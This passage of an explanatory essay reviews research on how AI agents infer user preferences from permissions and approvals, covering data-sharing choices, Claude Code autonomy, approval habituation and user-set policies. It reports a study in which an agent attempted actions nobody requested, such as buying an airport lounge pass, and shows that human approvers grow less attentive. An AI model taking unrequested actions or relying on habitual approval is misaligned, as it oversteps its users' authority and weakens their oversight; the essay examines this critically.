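People's choices therefore moved in the direction of higher expected utility, at least in imagined situations. But Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary the cost of asking, which You and colleagues' models handled worst, so we can't conclude that people handle the decision better than language models do.

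### What people let agents do

A designer might hope to learn users' utilities from the permissions they grant. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant might share, participants could choose always, yes but ask next time, no but ask next time, or never. They chose "always" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment and "never" in 2.9%. For finance, the figures were 22.2% and 16.9%.

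Let q be the probability that the agent will share something the user would have refused to share, H the harm this would do, and c the utility lost by being asked. If asking would prevent the harm, automatic sharing is better when

qH < c

The difference between finance and entertainment suggests that qH is usually higher for finance, unless people mind questions about finance less. But the choice doesn't reveal q and H separately. In an invented example, a question lowers each of two people's utility by 1. The first expects a 1% chance of a harm of 50, and the second expects a 25% chance of a harm of 2. Both have qH = 0.5, so both would choose "always". If the agent became more reliable, the first person might still want protection against the rare serious mistake, but the agent couldn't infer from their earlier choice how serious it would be.

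When participants wrongly believed that the task required a piece of data, they shared it with the assistant about 78% of the time. Those choices reflect a mistaken belief about the task as well as the participants' objectives.

A survey of 289 US adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), found that people distinguish how much of a task an agent should do from who should have authority over it. For example, someone may want an agent to do all the work of booking a trip but still want to approve the payment, which a single autonomy setting can't express.

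Records of real use show actual choices rather than hypothetical ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

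The agent also asked for clarification more often as tasks got harder, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret as a preference. At the time, the program asked for approval of each action by default, and some new users may not have changed the setting. Experienced users may also use the program for different tasks than new users do.

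### Why approval is weak evidence of preference

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most single actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. The company tested how carefully people read the requests by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

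The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and the company published the result while promoting an automated replacement for manual approval. But other evidence also suggests that people pay less attention over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved 30.1% of AI-written code changes early on and 36.8% later, while making less effort to comment. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same period.

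An agent learns little from such approvals. Suppose a user approves 99% of the actions they want and, like the testers, 86.4% of those they don't. If the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the user wants a certain kind of action, one approval should raise this to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.864), or about 53%, while one refusal should lower it to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.136), or about 7%. Ten approvals would raise it to about 80% if each were a separate judgement, but if they all come from the same habit, those after the first add almost nothing.

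People's stated rules and their later approvals can also conflict. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 35 people without software backgrounds set rules for an agent that would spend money, send messages, delete things and read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. During a simulated day, the agent attempted actions that nobody had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass. When their rules led the agent to ask about these actions, they approved 67% of them. People in another group, who were asked about every action, approved only 40% of the same kinds of request.

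In the two comparison groups, the agent's final actions matched people's earlier stated preferences only about three-quarters of the time. The mismatch doesn't show whether the stated preference or the final action was the mistake. A person may approve a lounge pass because the details make it attractive, or because saying yes is easier than thinking about it. To tell these apart, a designer could later ask users whether they still endorse a sample of their approvals.

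In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), 20 students used an agent for everyday tasks. They regretted letting it act without showing them the action first, even when they rated the result as successful. Having a say was apparently a separate objective for these users, and a utility function that scored only the finished task would omit it.

These problems limit what an agent can safely learn from past permissions. Wu and colleagues built a program that predicted their participants' sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Such predictions could reduce the number of questions, but the figure measures agreement with what people chose, which may not be what they would endorse on reflection. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, which fits Tang and colleagues' rule that an agent may not infer permission from behaviour. An agent could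 still use past choices to decide which requests to show first or explain in more detail, because a wrong guess there does less harm.
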